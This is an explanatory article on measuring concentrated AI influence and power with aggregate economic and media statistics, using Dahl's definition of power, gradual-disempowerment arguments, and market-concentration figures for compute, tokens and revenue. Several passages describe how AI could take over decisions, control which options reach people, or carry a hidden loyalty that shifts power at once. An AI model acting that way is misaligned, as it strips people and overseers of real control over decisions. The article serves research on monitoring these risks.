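# Detecting concentrated AI influence through aggregate economic and media statistics

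## What would count as concentrated AI influence, and why look for it in aggregate statistics?

Concentrated AI influence is a disproportionate ability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or of the few people and organisations who control them, to change what others do, buy, read or decide. Nobody can observe it directly, but it may leave traces in aggregate statistics, which are totals and averages that describe a whole society. These include the market shares of AI companies, the division of national income between workers and owners, the audiences of news sites, estimates of how much published text AI wrote, and AI companies' own counts of what customers do with their products. An indicator is a figure that someone measures regularly as a sign of something hidden.

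Interest in such indicators comes largely from a worry about slow change. Writing on AI risk has mostly described sudden events, in which an AI system or a group using one seizes control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that people could instead lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI replaces them in work and in decisions, without any system seizing control. Such a loss would have no single date, so detecting it requires looking at trends. The easiest trend to measure is how much people use AI, but use can be high while influence is very low, as in a country where everybody uses AI just to check their spelling.

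### Influence as a change in what others do

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Someone who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right gets full obedience and has no power at all, because the drivers would keep to the right anyway. A policeman who sends the same traffic off its usual course does have power. Dahl turned the idea into a subtraction:

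M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

Here P is a probability, w is something A does, x is B's response, and M is the amount of A's power. In one of Dahl's illustrations, the Senate votes for a tax increase with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for it on television and 0.1 if not, so M is 0.3. When the two probabilities are equal, M is zero and A has no power over B, no matter how often B does what A wants.

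Suppose an AI shopping assistant recommends a brand of kettle and 70% of its users buy that brand. If 68% would have bought it anyway, M is 0.02. The company's sales records contain only the first figure. Dahl met the same difficulty when ranking US senators by how often the Senate voted their way. A senator who guesses the majority's view and votes with it ranks at the top, even though the Senate has power over the senator. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. It is a serious problem for measuring AI influence because developers train many recommendation systems to guess what users already want.

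Dahl restricted the definition to relations among people. The philosopher Adam Bales applies it to AI systems in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. The definition still works fairly well there, since Dahl's measure does not depend on what A intends, and an AI system can change what people do whether or not it has intentions.

The definition also gives us a way to sort the available statistics. Dahl separated the base of power (everything A could draw on), the means by which A exploits it, and B's responses. For AI, these become resources (chips, data centres, money and customers), use (queries, subscriptions and automated tasks) and effects (the purchases, votes, beliefs and decisions that would have gone differently without the AI). In Dahl's view, comparing bases or means compares power only to the extent that it supports an inference about responses. *Three approaches to the measurement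 of power in international relations* (Hart, 1976) reaches a similar view about states, preferring to measure control over events and outcomes rather than control over resources or other actors.

Most existing figures fall short of this standard. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) assembles a statistical baseline for the spread of AI through the economy, using AI investment, adoption by firms, robot installations, data-centre electricity demand and labour-market projections. It concludes that no single indicator is enough. Nearly all of these indicators measure resources or use rather than effects. Effects are harder to measure because they require a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. An experiment can provide that comparison by giving the AI's advice to only half the participants, but a national total ordinarily can't.

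Even good measurements of effects would be hard to combine into one number. Dahl saw no satisfying way to merge the range of responses an actor controls, the number of people affected and the change in probability into a single scale. For example, there is no obvious scale for comparing the power of a professor who can bring ten students to a Friday examination with that of a police force that can stop half the illegal parking near campus. Any composite number for AI influence, such as the proposed AI Power Disparity Index, has the same problem.

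### Two cases that leave different traces

"AI influence" can mean that a few people or firms use AI to gain power over everyone else, or that AI systems take over decisions without anyone in particular gaining power.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs deal with power concentrated in human hands. An actor might get ahead by having better access to advanced models, by controlling chips and data centres, or by benefiting more than others from AI that everyone can buy. Their framework separates acquiring power from exercising it. An actor must first acquire power, then use it to disempower a majority, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Their evidence on hardware, for example that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, concerns acquisition and does not show what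 the three companies can make anyone do.

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with the handover of decisions to AI systems. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without human workers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can fill these roles, competition pushes each firm and government to let it, and the dependence that gave ordinary people leverage weakens. Bales calls the end of such a process disenfranchisement, a condition in which humans no longer influence the shape of civilisation. This can happen without any human coming out ahead. The forum essay *human empowerment in an ai society* compares the situation to an arms race, where every participant can end up trapped in an outcome that none of them wanted.

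A statistic can detect one of these cases and miss the other. If a hundred AI suppliers of equal size had systems that chose the staff, prices and suppliers of every company in a country, a measure of market concentration would be near its minimum even though human managers decided almost nothing. The same measure would be at its maximum if everyone used a single supplier's systems but routinely overruled them, though the handover of decisions to AI would have barely begun. One case can also lead to the other. If thousands of firms delegate their purchasing to one developer's system, nobody need gain at first, but the developer can then influence those purchases, and the handover becomes a concentration of human power when it does.

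### Why totals might move first, and why they might not

Small influences on many people are easier to see in the total than in any one person's behavior. If an AI purchasing assistant raises the chance that a buyer chooses a certain supplier from 0.10 to 0.12, no buyer could notice the change, and no journalist could find an incident to report. Across a million buyers, the supplier gets 20,000 extra orders.

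The same pattern can arise with delegation. In the interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), published by the research organisation RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux points out that each decision to hand a task to AI may make sense, while millions of them together can leave no human really deciding anything. A long statistical series helps reveal such a change because it provides a baseline. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US national output at around 60% for over a century. A lasting departure from such a steady figure would stand out, even if every dismissal and software purchase behind it looked ordinary.

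The alternative is to study individual cases in bulk. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) does this with conversations between people and AI assistants, looking for signs that a user is forming inaccurate beliefs or handing over personal judgements. For example, a user might have the assistant write a complete script for a value-laden decision and then apparently follow it word for word. The paper found that the potential for disempowerment rose over time in conversations on which users had given feedback, but could not establish why. Such studies come much closer to measuring effects than national totals do, but they cover only individual users, and much of the influence at issue runs through firms, media and governments.

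Influence can shift in several ways without any sign of trouble in the totals. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which output grows quickly and people get richer in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions shrinks, so the usual headline figures look excellent throughout. Influence can also shift when economic ties are rearranged. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a country that used to trade with two partners and comes to rely on one. Its total trade may hardly change, but the remaining partner can now do it serious harm.

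Influence over the options themselves is even harder to detect. In what RAND's interview calls agenda control, the AI system casts no vote but determines which options reach the people who do, and they never learn what it left out. A count of decisions would record all of these as human. Annual or quarterly statistics would also be too slow for some of the cases Stead and Hobbs include, in which power shifts at once after someone hacks AI systems or gives them a hidden loyalty.

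Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to predicting the future from trends. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that strengthens the trends they extrapolate but leave out feedback that would check them, such as organised resistance and changes in public attitude, so the trends could branch or reverse. The objection seems right about forecasts but matters less for monitoring, since a regularly updated series can also record a reversal. Jedlička also draws on the sociological finding that descriptions can alter what they describe, as when a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to empty a sound bank. A widely read index of AI influence might provoke resistance that reduces that influence, or persuade people that resistance is pointless.

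### The measurements that Kulveit and colleagues propose

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, note that no widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion of human decision-making. The list in *Gradual Disempowerment* is a useful starting point because it covers the economy, culture and politics. Its main items appear below, with the total each would need and what it would capture.

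| Proposed metric | Share of what? | What it would mostly capture |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, as a category apart from labour and capital | All national output | Resources |
| Major corporate decisions made primarily by AI | All major corporate decisions | Use, and effects where humans would have chosen otherwise |
| Spending by AI without human supervision | All spending, if expressed as a share | Use |
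| Widely consumed content made primarily by AI | All widely consumed content | Use |
| Complexity of legislation | Not a share | An indirect sign of effects |

Conventional accounts divide income between workers and owners, so they count an AI system's earnings as its owner's profit and don't distinguish them from a warehouse's profit. A separate category for AI in GDP would show how much of the economy runs on AI, but not whether people or AI systems direct the money.

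The corporate-decision metric comes closest to the handover case and is probably the hardest to build. No office keeps a register of major corporate decisions, and it is hard to judge whether an AI "primarily" made a decision when, for example, a board formally approves an AI-written plan after ten minutes. Unsupervised spending is easier to measure because payments leave records, but someone has to mark which payments no human approved. It is important that the content metric covers only what people widely consume, because a million AI-written pages without readers would raise a count of published text without influencing anyone. The complexity of legislation is a proxy for whether humans can still understand the law, but statutes can also become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI.

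Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking the depth of relationships between people and AI, the role of AI in courts, policy-making and security forces, and its part in lobbying, where economic power turns into political power. They concede that an outside reference point is often missing, and they don't resolve how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, raises the same problem with adoption figures, because if everyone has AI write their code, they may have less control or considerably more. One of its suggestions is to send human overseers cases they ought to reject and count how many they let through. This is a small experiment of the kind Dahl's formula calls for, since it tests whether the human affects the result.

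Moon and Boudreaux start from the decision-making group. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome together, and minimal if losing any member would leave it unable to do so. In a committee of five that decides by majority, every minimal coalition has three members. If AI systems hold two of the five seats, the number stays at three, but some winning coalitions need only one human. Their metrics therefore track both the size of the minimal coalitions and who belongs to them. These metrics measure power more closely than any adoption rate does, but they require knowing how each body really decides, which national statistics do not record.

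### Shares and measures of concentration

Much of the evidence on AI comes as shares, and a share is only as informative as the total used as its denominator. Four standard measures summarise how unequal a set of shares is.

The four-firm concentration ratio, or CR4, is the combined market share of the four largest firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to review mergers, is the sum of all firms' squared percentage shares. It ranges from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. For firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market, it is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring gives larger firms more weight, so the largest firm contributes more than half of that total. Divided by 10,000, the index is the probability that two randomly chosen dollars of sales went to the same firm, which is 0.3 in this example.

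The effective number of firms is 10,000 divided by the HHI. Here it is 3.3, so this four-firm market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal firms. Political scientists use the same formula to count parties in a legislature. The Gini coefficient, often used for income, is the average gap in share between all pairs of firms, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one firm among many has the whole market.

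| Market shares (%) | CR4 | HHI | Effective number | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 100 | 3,000 | 3.3 | 0.25 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 9,412 | 1.1 | 0.72 |
| 50, 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0 | 0 |

CR4 is the same for these markets. The Gini coefficient is zero for a market split equally between two giants, because it measures inequality among the firms counted and ignores how few there are. It also depends on which firms are counted. Adding 96 firms with no sales to the first market raises the Gini from 0.25 to 0.97 but leaves the HHI at 3,000. The Gini is therefore a poor measure for a market with few sellers, but a better one for, say, the distribution of computing power across all countries.

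The choice of denominator can matter more than the choice of measure. Suppose the first row describes sales of AI services, and an analyst then adds an equal amount of AI work that a great many small organisations do for themselves on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The four companies' shares halve to 20, 15, 10 and 5%. The HHI drops to about 750 and the effective number rises above 13, only because the analyst changed what to count.

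A count by company can also understate concentration when several companies rely on the same source. If the companies with 30 and 20% both resell one developer's model, a count by developer gives shares of 50, 40 and 10%, an HHI of 4,200 and an effective number of 2.4. Abeltino and colleagues review research on company ownership that found the same problem on a larger scale. Shareholders without a majority stake can exercise disproportionate control through chains of ownership, which ordinary concentration ratios do not show.

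## How concentrated is the AI industry?

The choice of denominator matters as much for the real AI industry as for the invented markets above. Google owns more AI computing power than any other company, but OpenAI probably uses the most among leading developers. By mid-2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek was the largest supplier on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of AI models.

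### Who owns the chips

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips. It works out total sales from the accounts of Nvidia and other vendors, then assigns the chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Because chips differ in computing power, Epoch converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip by comparing how many simple operations each can perform per second. A Google TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

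On this measure, Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (the five largest hyperscalers, the US companies with the most data-centre capacity) held 71% of the world's AI computing power, or compute, in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google at roughly 25% of the world's compute, the equivalent of 5 million H100s, and all Chinese companies together at just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any capacity those companies rent abroad. Meta had about 10%, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft together owned at most about 61%, somewhat less than the two-thirds that Stead and Hobbs give for them.

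These figures are enough to put a floor under the HHI. With Google at 25%, the other four hyperscalers share 46%, and the index is lowest if they share it equally, at 11.5% each:

25² + 4 × 11.5² = 625 + 529 = 1,154

Any unequal split gives a higher HHI. Shares of 20, 15, 8 and 3%, for instance, would give 1,323. The remaining 29% of the world's compute adds almost nothing if thousands of small owners hold it, and about 280 if three equal owners do. So the HHI is at least about 1,150, which means chip ownership is at least as concentrated as it would be among 8.7 equal owners.

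US merger guidelines provide a benchmark for concentration. Under the 2023 guidelines, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. The 2010 version set those limits at 2,500 and 200, and the 2023 version returned to the 1992 levels (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The FTC announced under its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect, and the Department of Justice said in a memo that it would use them "until further notice". The Global Legal Post's *United States* (2026) still described them as retained in July 2026.

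A floor of 1,154 is well below 1,800. The Department of Justice recounts that the first guidelines to use the index, in 1982, called a market between 1,000 and 1,800 "moderately concentrated". According to the same document, when firms with shares a and b merge, the HHI rises by 2ab. If Google bought one of the other four hyperscalers at 11.5%, the index would rise by 2 × 25 × 11.5 = 575, raising the floor to 1,729. The unassigned 29% would then have to add only 71 points for the presumption to apply.

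The comparison is loose, though, because merger guidelines deal with firms that compete for the same customers, and the world's stock of AI chips isn't a market in that sense. Meta, for example, sells no computing time. For cloud services alone, the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* cites a 74% share for the three largest providers in 2023, which implies an HHI of at least 1,825. The brief also cites a 90% share for Nvidia in graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip on which most AI runs, and that share alone adds 8,100 to the HHI. But the GPU share leaves out other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs. Across all the leading AI chips, Epoch's figures suggest that Nvidia had supplied about two-thirds of the computing power sold by the end of 2025.

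The ownership estimates also have weaknesses. Epoch AI attributes ownership informally, so it may count a data centre partly owned by outside investors as belonging entirely to one technology company. Vendors record a sale when they deliver chips to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, weeks or months before anyone can use them. A significant minority of the compute is in a category called "Other". The figures also age quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is about a tenth of all the AI compute that vendors had sold by the end of 2025.

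### Who uses the chips

Chip owners rent out much of their hardware. Epoch counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little hardware, hardly appear in its ownership figures. In September 2026 Epoch therefore published separate estimates of chip use by five frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cover research, training and inference (running a finished model to answer requests). The last two columns below show shares calculated from the median estimates, using two different denominators.

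| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of all operating AI compute, if that was 16 million | Share of the five developers' compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% | 16% |
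| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% | 10% |

Among the five developers alone, the HHI is about 2,200, well above the merger threshold. When their shares are calculated from all AI compute, the same five contribute only about 325 points. The first figure exaggerates concentration because it leaves out every other developer, including all the Chinese ones, while the second includes much computing unrelated to frontier models.

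The total amount of AI compute in use is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that vendors had sold by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million were running by then, and if they take two, about 12 million were. The five developers' 6.1 million is 38% of the first figure and 51% of the second. Epoch concluded from slightly earlier estimates that the five probably used less than half, with OpenAI at 10 to 15%.

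Much of the rest goes to smaller developers, open-weight models and recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch tries to exclude recommender systems from its figures for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, but admits that the line is blurry. Excluding them makes sense for tracking the race to build better models but less sense for studying influence, because the system that ranks an Instagram feed is also a large AI model and may affect people's behavior more than a chatbot does.

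It is also unclear whose computing to count when a model runs on another company's service. Microsoft and Amazon, among others, sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) attributes this computing to Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for it, but not to OpenAI, because OpenAI does not. This choice could change the estimates by 10 to 25%. It also depends partly on who controls the chips, since OpenAI cannot redirect Microsoft's chips to its own research.

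The trend in concentration may matter more than its current level. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch illustrates the effect of a lasting gap with two developers that start with 20% of the world's compute between them. If they quadruple their compute every year while the total triples, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch calls the illustration naive, and it is, because the total would have to keep tripling at enormous cost. Still, the direction seems right so far. In November 2026, Epoch estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

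### Tokens

Token counts are a closer measure of what AI systems do than compute, which measures a resource. Tokens are the short pieces of text in which suppliers count and bill AI use. Most developers don't publish comparable token counts, so researchers have relied heavily on OpenRouter, which does.

OpenRouter's figures have changed sharply. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025), a study by OpenRouter staff and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that open-weight models had reached about a third of tokens by late 2025. In a mid-2026 snapshot, the venture capitalist Tunguz put their share at 69.1%. Chinese developers drove much of this growth. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) reports that they had 52% of the nine largest suppliers' tokens in April 2026, up from 15% a year earlier. DeepSeek, the largest supplier, had about 16% by the middle of the year. If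 no supplier has more than 16%, the HHI can't exceed about 1,550 (six suppliers at 16% and one at 4%), so no supplier looks dominant by tokens on OpenRouter.

But OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the industry. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated that it handled just under 1% of the inference market. Their definition of that market excludes subscription chatbots such as ChatGPT, so OpenRouter's share of all AI use must have been smaller still. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which sells access to models, processed about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, roughly as many as OpenRouter handled in the whole year.

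OpenRouter's customers are also unrepresentative. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, describe them as mostly app developers, with a disproportionate number from young companies. Programming made up nearly half of recent tokens and role-play about 15%. The data leave out a bank that buys directly from Anthropic or through Amazon, which biases the figures against closed models. They also leave out a company that runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers, which biases the figures against open models. Nobody has good figures for self-hosted use, so the size of the overall bias is unknown.

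Price also distorts token shares, because cheap tokens count as much as expensive ones and people use more of what is cheap. Nagle and Yue found that closed models averaged 80% of the tokens in their data but over 95% of the revenue, because their tokens cost about six times as much. At prices of 6 and 1, 80 closed-model tokens bring in 480 and the other 20 tokens bring in 20, which gives closed models 96% of revenue. In Tunguz's snapshot, closed models had only 31% of tokens, but the same price gap would give them about 73% of spending. A tenfold gap, the low end of the range that CodeSOTA gives for premium suppliers, would give them 82%.

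Spending isn't necessarily a better measure than token counts. If a cheap model and an expensive one both recommend a supplier, the cheap model's advice may be just as persuasive. But token counts include the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, so a coding assistant that reads a hundred files to change one line will have a large count despite its small effect.

### Revenue and users

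The AI industry looks far more concentrated when measured by revenue than by OpenRouter's tokens. Epoch reported in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earned only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earned from AI. One reason is that any cloud company can host an open-weight model, and customers then pay the host. The developer may earn nothing from a model that millions of people use, so revenue understates the reach of developers like DeepSeek.

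Revenue figures also depend on the accounting method. If a cloud company sells $100 worth of access to a model and passes $20 to the developer, one method records $100 as the developer's revenue and the other records $20. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI counted only its share of sales through Microsoft before 2026, while Anthropic counted the full sale price.

Epoch AI estimates that roughly $1 billion of Anthropic's $4.5 billion revenue in 2025 came from sales through cloud companies. If Anthropic had recorded only a fifth of those sales as revenue, as OpenAI did, its total would have been about 18% lower, at $3.7 billion. Any estimate of a company's share of industry revenue would also soon be out of date. Epoch notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue, which scales up a recent period to a full year, was $9 billion at the start of 2026 and reportedly close to $45 billion by May.

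Google owns more AI compute than any other company, but a ranking by sales of AI services leaves out a large part of what Google and Meta, two of the richest AI companies, earn from AI. Both use AI to select advertisements and content, and both credit it with recent growth in advertising, but neither publishes how much money this brings in.

User counts are hard to turn into market shares. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's user count at around one billion worldwide. Companies can count either weekly or monthly users, and the two kinds of total can't be combined because someone who opens an app once a month appears in the monthly total but usually not in the weekly one. Someone who uses two companies' apps counts twice. A person who asks one question a week also counts the same as a programmer who has AI agents running all day. In addition, Google places AI-written summaries in its search results, and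 these reach people who have never opened its chatbot.

### Does turnover among the leaders answer the worry?

A high market share is less worrying if nobody keeps it for long. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter typically held its position for only a few months. The ten most used models in December 2025 had about 60% of tokens that month. The same ten had about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) were each the leading developer at some point that year.

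Prices also suggest real competition. The lowest price for a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of about a thousand in two years. The OECD counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% over the same period. A company in this market can't easily raise prices or worsen its terms, because a better or cheaper model will probably appear within months.

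Models turn over much faster than companies do, though. In programming, the lead on OpenRouter passed from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 to its Claude 3.7 and then to Claude 4 and 4.5. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models took customers mainly from older Sonnet models. Dozens of developers of open-weight models entered the market, but the number of closed-model developers on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April 2025. The three companies that led in 2025 are all among the five large users of compute in the table above. DeepSeek's rise in 2026 is better evidence that the market is open, since DeepSeek is outside this group, but it happened on a platform where cheap models do especially well.

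Measured concentration also depends on the period chosen. Suppose three developers take turns serving the entire market for four months each. The HHI is 10,000 in every month, but over the whole year each developer has a third of the market and the HHI is 3,333. The annual figure is the better guide to whether one company can exploit its customers for long, while the monthly figure is more useful for dangers that need only a short time, such as the cases Stead and Hobbs describe in which a hidden loyalty in widely used systems shifts power at once.

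The lead in models can also change hands while the same few companies continue to supply the computing power. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the leading model changed repeatedly, while the hyperscalers' share of compute rose by eight percentage points. A newcomer that displaces OpenAI will probably rent its chips from the same few companies. When demand for its models surged in early 2026, Anthropic signed for more capacity from Amazon and Google and agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its competitor xAI. The OECD similarly finds that leadership in models is highly contested while chips and cloud services remain concentrated. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, also describe fierce competition among the leading developers but argue that economies of scale and scope may push the market towards greater concentration.

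This turnover has little bearing on whether people hand decisions over to AI systems. If a thousand firms let AI choose their suppliers, switching from one developer's model to another's does not return that decision to a person.

It is also unclear how many customers switch models. In *Demand for LLMs*, an early analysis of OpenRouter, Fradkin (2025) found that apps commonly used several models at once, which should make switching easy. But OpenRouter is designed for switching, so it attracts people who want to switch. Demirer and colleagues also had records of individual firms from Microsoft's Azure. In any month, more than half of these firms used a single model, and most of the rest still sent over 90% of their use to one. They interpret this as experimentation rather than a lasting reliance on several models.

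OpenRouter's volume grew about elevenfold in a year, according to CodeSOTA's figures. In a market growing this fast, a supplier can lose share without losing customers. A supplier that began the year with half the market and kept serving the same number of tokens would end it with less than 5%. Some of the recorded turnover seems to fit this pattern. When Google released Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, both models quickly became popular, but Demirer and colleagues saw no immediate fall in the use of other models.

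## When does a large market share give a company power over others?

A large market share gives a company power only if its customers or suppliers can't easily go elsewhere. Economists use the term "market power" for the ability to set prices or terms that others can't escape by switching. Suppose two companies in different countries each sell 60% of their country's AI services. Customers of the first can move to a rival by changing a few lines of code, so it would lose most of them if it doubled its prices. Customers of the second have built their records, software and staff training around its system, and leaving would take them two years. The HHI could still be the same in both countries, because it is calculated only from market shares.

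### Why economists distrust concentration figures

From the 1950s into the 1970s, many economists studied competition by testing whether profits or prices were higher in industries with a higher HHI. Berry, Gaynor and Scott Morton (2019) explain in *Do Increasing Markups Matter?* why specialists gave this up. The main problem is that very different events produce the same pattern. Concentration and profit margins rise together when two firms merge and raise prices, which hurts customers, but also when one firm cuts its costs and wins customers from less efficient rivals, which may well benefit customers. DeepSeek's rise on OpenRouter looks more like the second case, since its models are cheap.

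The result also depends on how the analyst defines the market. When a national chain opens in a town that had one shop, it raises national concentration while lowering local concentration. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites research by Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues that found this pattern across the United States between 1990 and 2014. "AI services" is a similarly broad market. A company with 5% of it might supply nearly all the software that reads X-rays in a country's hospitals, and a hospital can't replace that software with a coding assistant.

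According to Akimitsu, the economist Carl Shapiro argued that a national market share may not match any market in which customers actually choose, and that a rising share may only show that customers prefer an efficient firm. People who disagree about policy accept both points. The US Council of Economic Advisers (2020) used them to argue against changing the goals of competition law. Baker and Scott Morton, in *Confronting Rising Market Power*, want stronger enforcement and believe that market power has risen, but they don't base that belief on trends in concentration.

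The usual reply is that authorities can still use concentration to decide where to look. Berry and colleagues accept that descriptive figures can help identify industries that deserve detailed study. Shapiro (2019), in *Protecting Competition in the American Economy*, calls for stricter merger control. The US merger threshold of 1,800 serves as a screen of this kind. Even a hostile commentary on the 2023 draft guidelines, PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far*, describes the presumption as rebuttable and notes that the authorities still have to persuade a court. The weight the index deserves is still disputed. In May 2026, members of the California Law Revision Commission (2026) were divided over whether to include it in their recommendation on mergers.

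The reply seems right but incomplete. A screen based on market shares catches only companies with a large share of whatever the analyst measured, so it can miss a company that has a tiny share of the AI industry's revenue but is the only maker of a part that everyone needs.

### Markups and the Lerner index

A more direct approach looks at prices. A markup is the gap between a product's price and its marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit. The Lerner index expresses the gap as a fraction of the price:

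L = (P − MC) / P

Here P is the price and MC is the marginal cost. If a developer charges $10 for a million tokens and spends $4 producing them, L is 0.6. Under textbook perfect competition, price equals marginal cost and L is zero. Akimitsu cites an estimate by De Loecker and colleagues that the average US markup rose from 21% over marginal cost in 1980 to 61% in the 2010s, which corresponds to a rise in L from 0.17 to 0.38.

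In one simple model, the Lerner index and the HHI are directly related. In the Cournot model, firms sell identical products and each decides how much to produce. Each firm's Lerner index then equals its market share divided by ε, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. Averaging over all firms, weighted by their shares, gives the squared shares that make up the HHI:

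average L = (s₁² + s₂² + ...) / ε = HHI / ε

With shares expressed as fractions, a market split 40, 30, 20 and 10% has an HHI of 0.3. The average Lerner index is then 0.3 if ε is 1, but only 0.1 if ε is 3. The same concentration can therefore go with very different markups, even in the model that suits the HHI best. Berry and colleagues point out that most industries don't fit this model. AI services, which vary widely in quality, fit it poorly.

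Computing the Lerner index is hard for any company because ordinary accounts do not record marginal cost. It is harder for AI companies, partly because many sell at an overall loss, which is little evidence of how high or low their index is. A developer that spends $5 billion on training a model and then sells its answers at a Lerner index of 0.6 needs $8.3 billion in sales to recover the training cost. Below that, it loses money despite its high markup, and the markup need not mean that it faces weak competition.

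Other developers may charge less than marginal cost to win customers who will later find it hard to leave. Their Lerner index is then negative while their market power is growing. The index is undefined for a free chatbot because the price is zero.

Marginal cost is ambiguous. One more answer costs little more than the electricity if a chip would otherwise be idle, but it takes computing time from another customer or from research if every chip is busy. Bundling also obscures the price. Suppose a software company adds an AI assistant to its office suite and raises the monthly fee from $20 to $23. The $3 increase is an unreliable measure of the assistant's price, because some customers would have paid $10 for it and others pay the extra only because they can't buy the suite without it.

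Even a perfectly measured Lerner index would reflect only power over prices. An AI assistant can steer its users towards certain suppliers or opinions while charging a competitive price.

### Mapping who depends on whom

Neither market shares nor markups show which companies depend on which others. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to record such ties for the whole industry. They started with 36 providers of AI models, including OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral AI and the data company Snowflake. For each provider and each month since November 2022, they searched Google using words such as "partnership", "investment" and "merger". They then used a language model to extract who supplied, funded or owned whom from the results, which included more than 13,000 news articles, press releases, blogs and other pages. They checked 50 of these relationships by hand,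 confirming 45 in full, finding one error and failing to verify the other four.

They then calculated an HHI from each company's share of all recorded relationships. Across all 3,677 companies, the HHI is 0.020, or 200 on the usual 10,000-point scale, for an effective number of 51. It is 0.054 for chips and other computing hardware (effective number 18) and 0.036 for models (effective number 28). The best-connected tenth of companies have 80% of the relationships.

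These values are far below the merger threshold of 1,800, but the two aren't comparable because each relationship counts towards the shares of both companies. If a monopolist supplied every other company in a network and there were no other ties, its share would be only 50%, and the HHI would be about 2,500.

The count also ignores how much money each relationship involves. OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft counts as one relationship in a given month, and so does Oracle's part in a $270 million funding round for the developer Cohere. The count also depends partly on news coverage, because a relationship is counted again in every month in which a document mentions it. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI therefore appears in all 48 months. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration. Weighting relationships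 by money would be difficult with public documents. In a single week of February 2026, they gave figures ranging from $20 billion to $100 billion for Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI.

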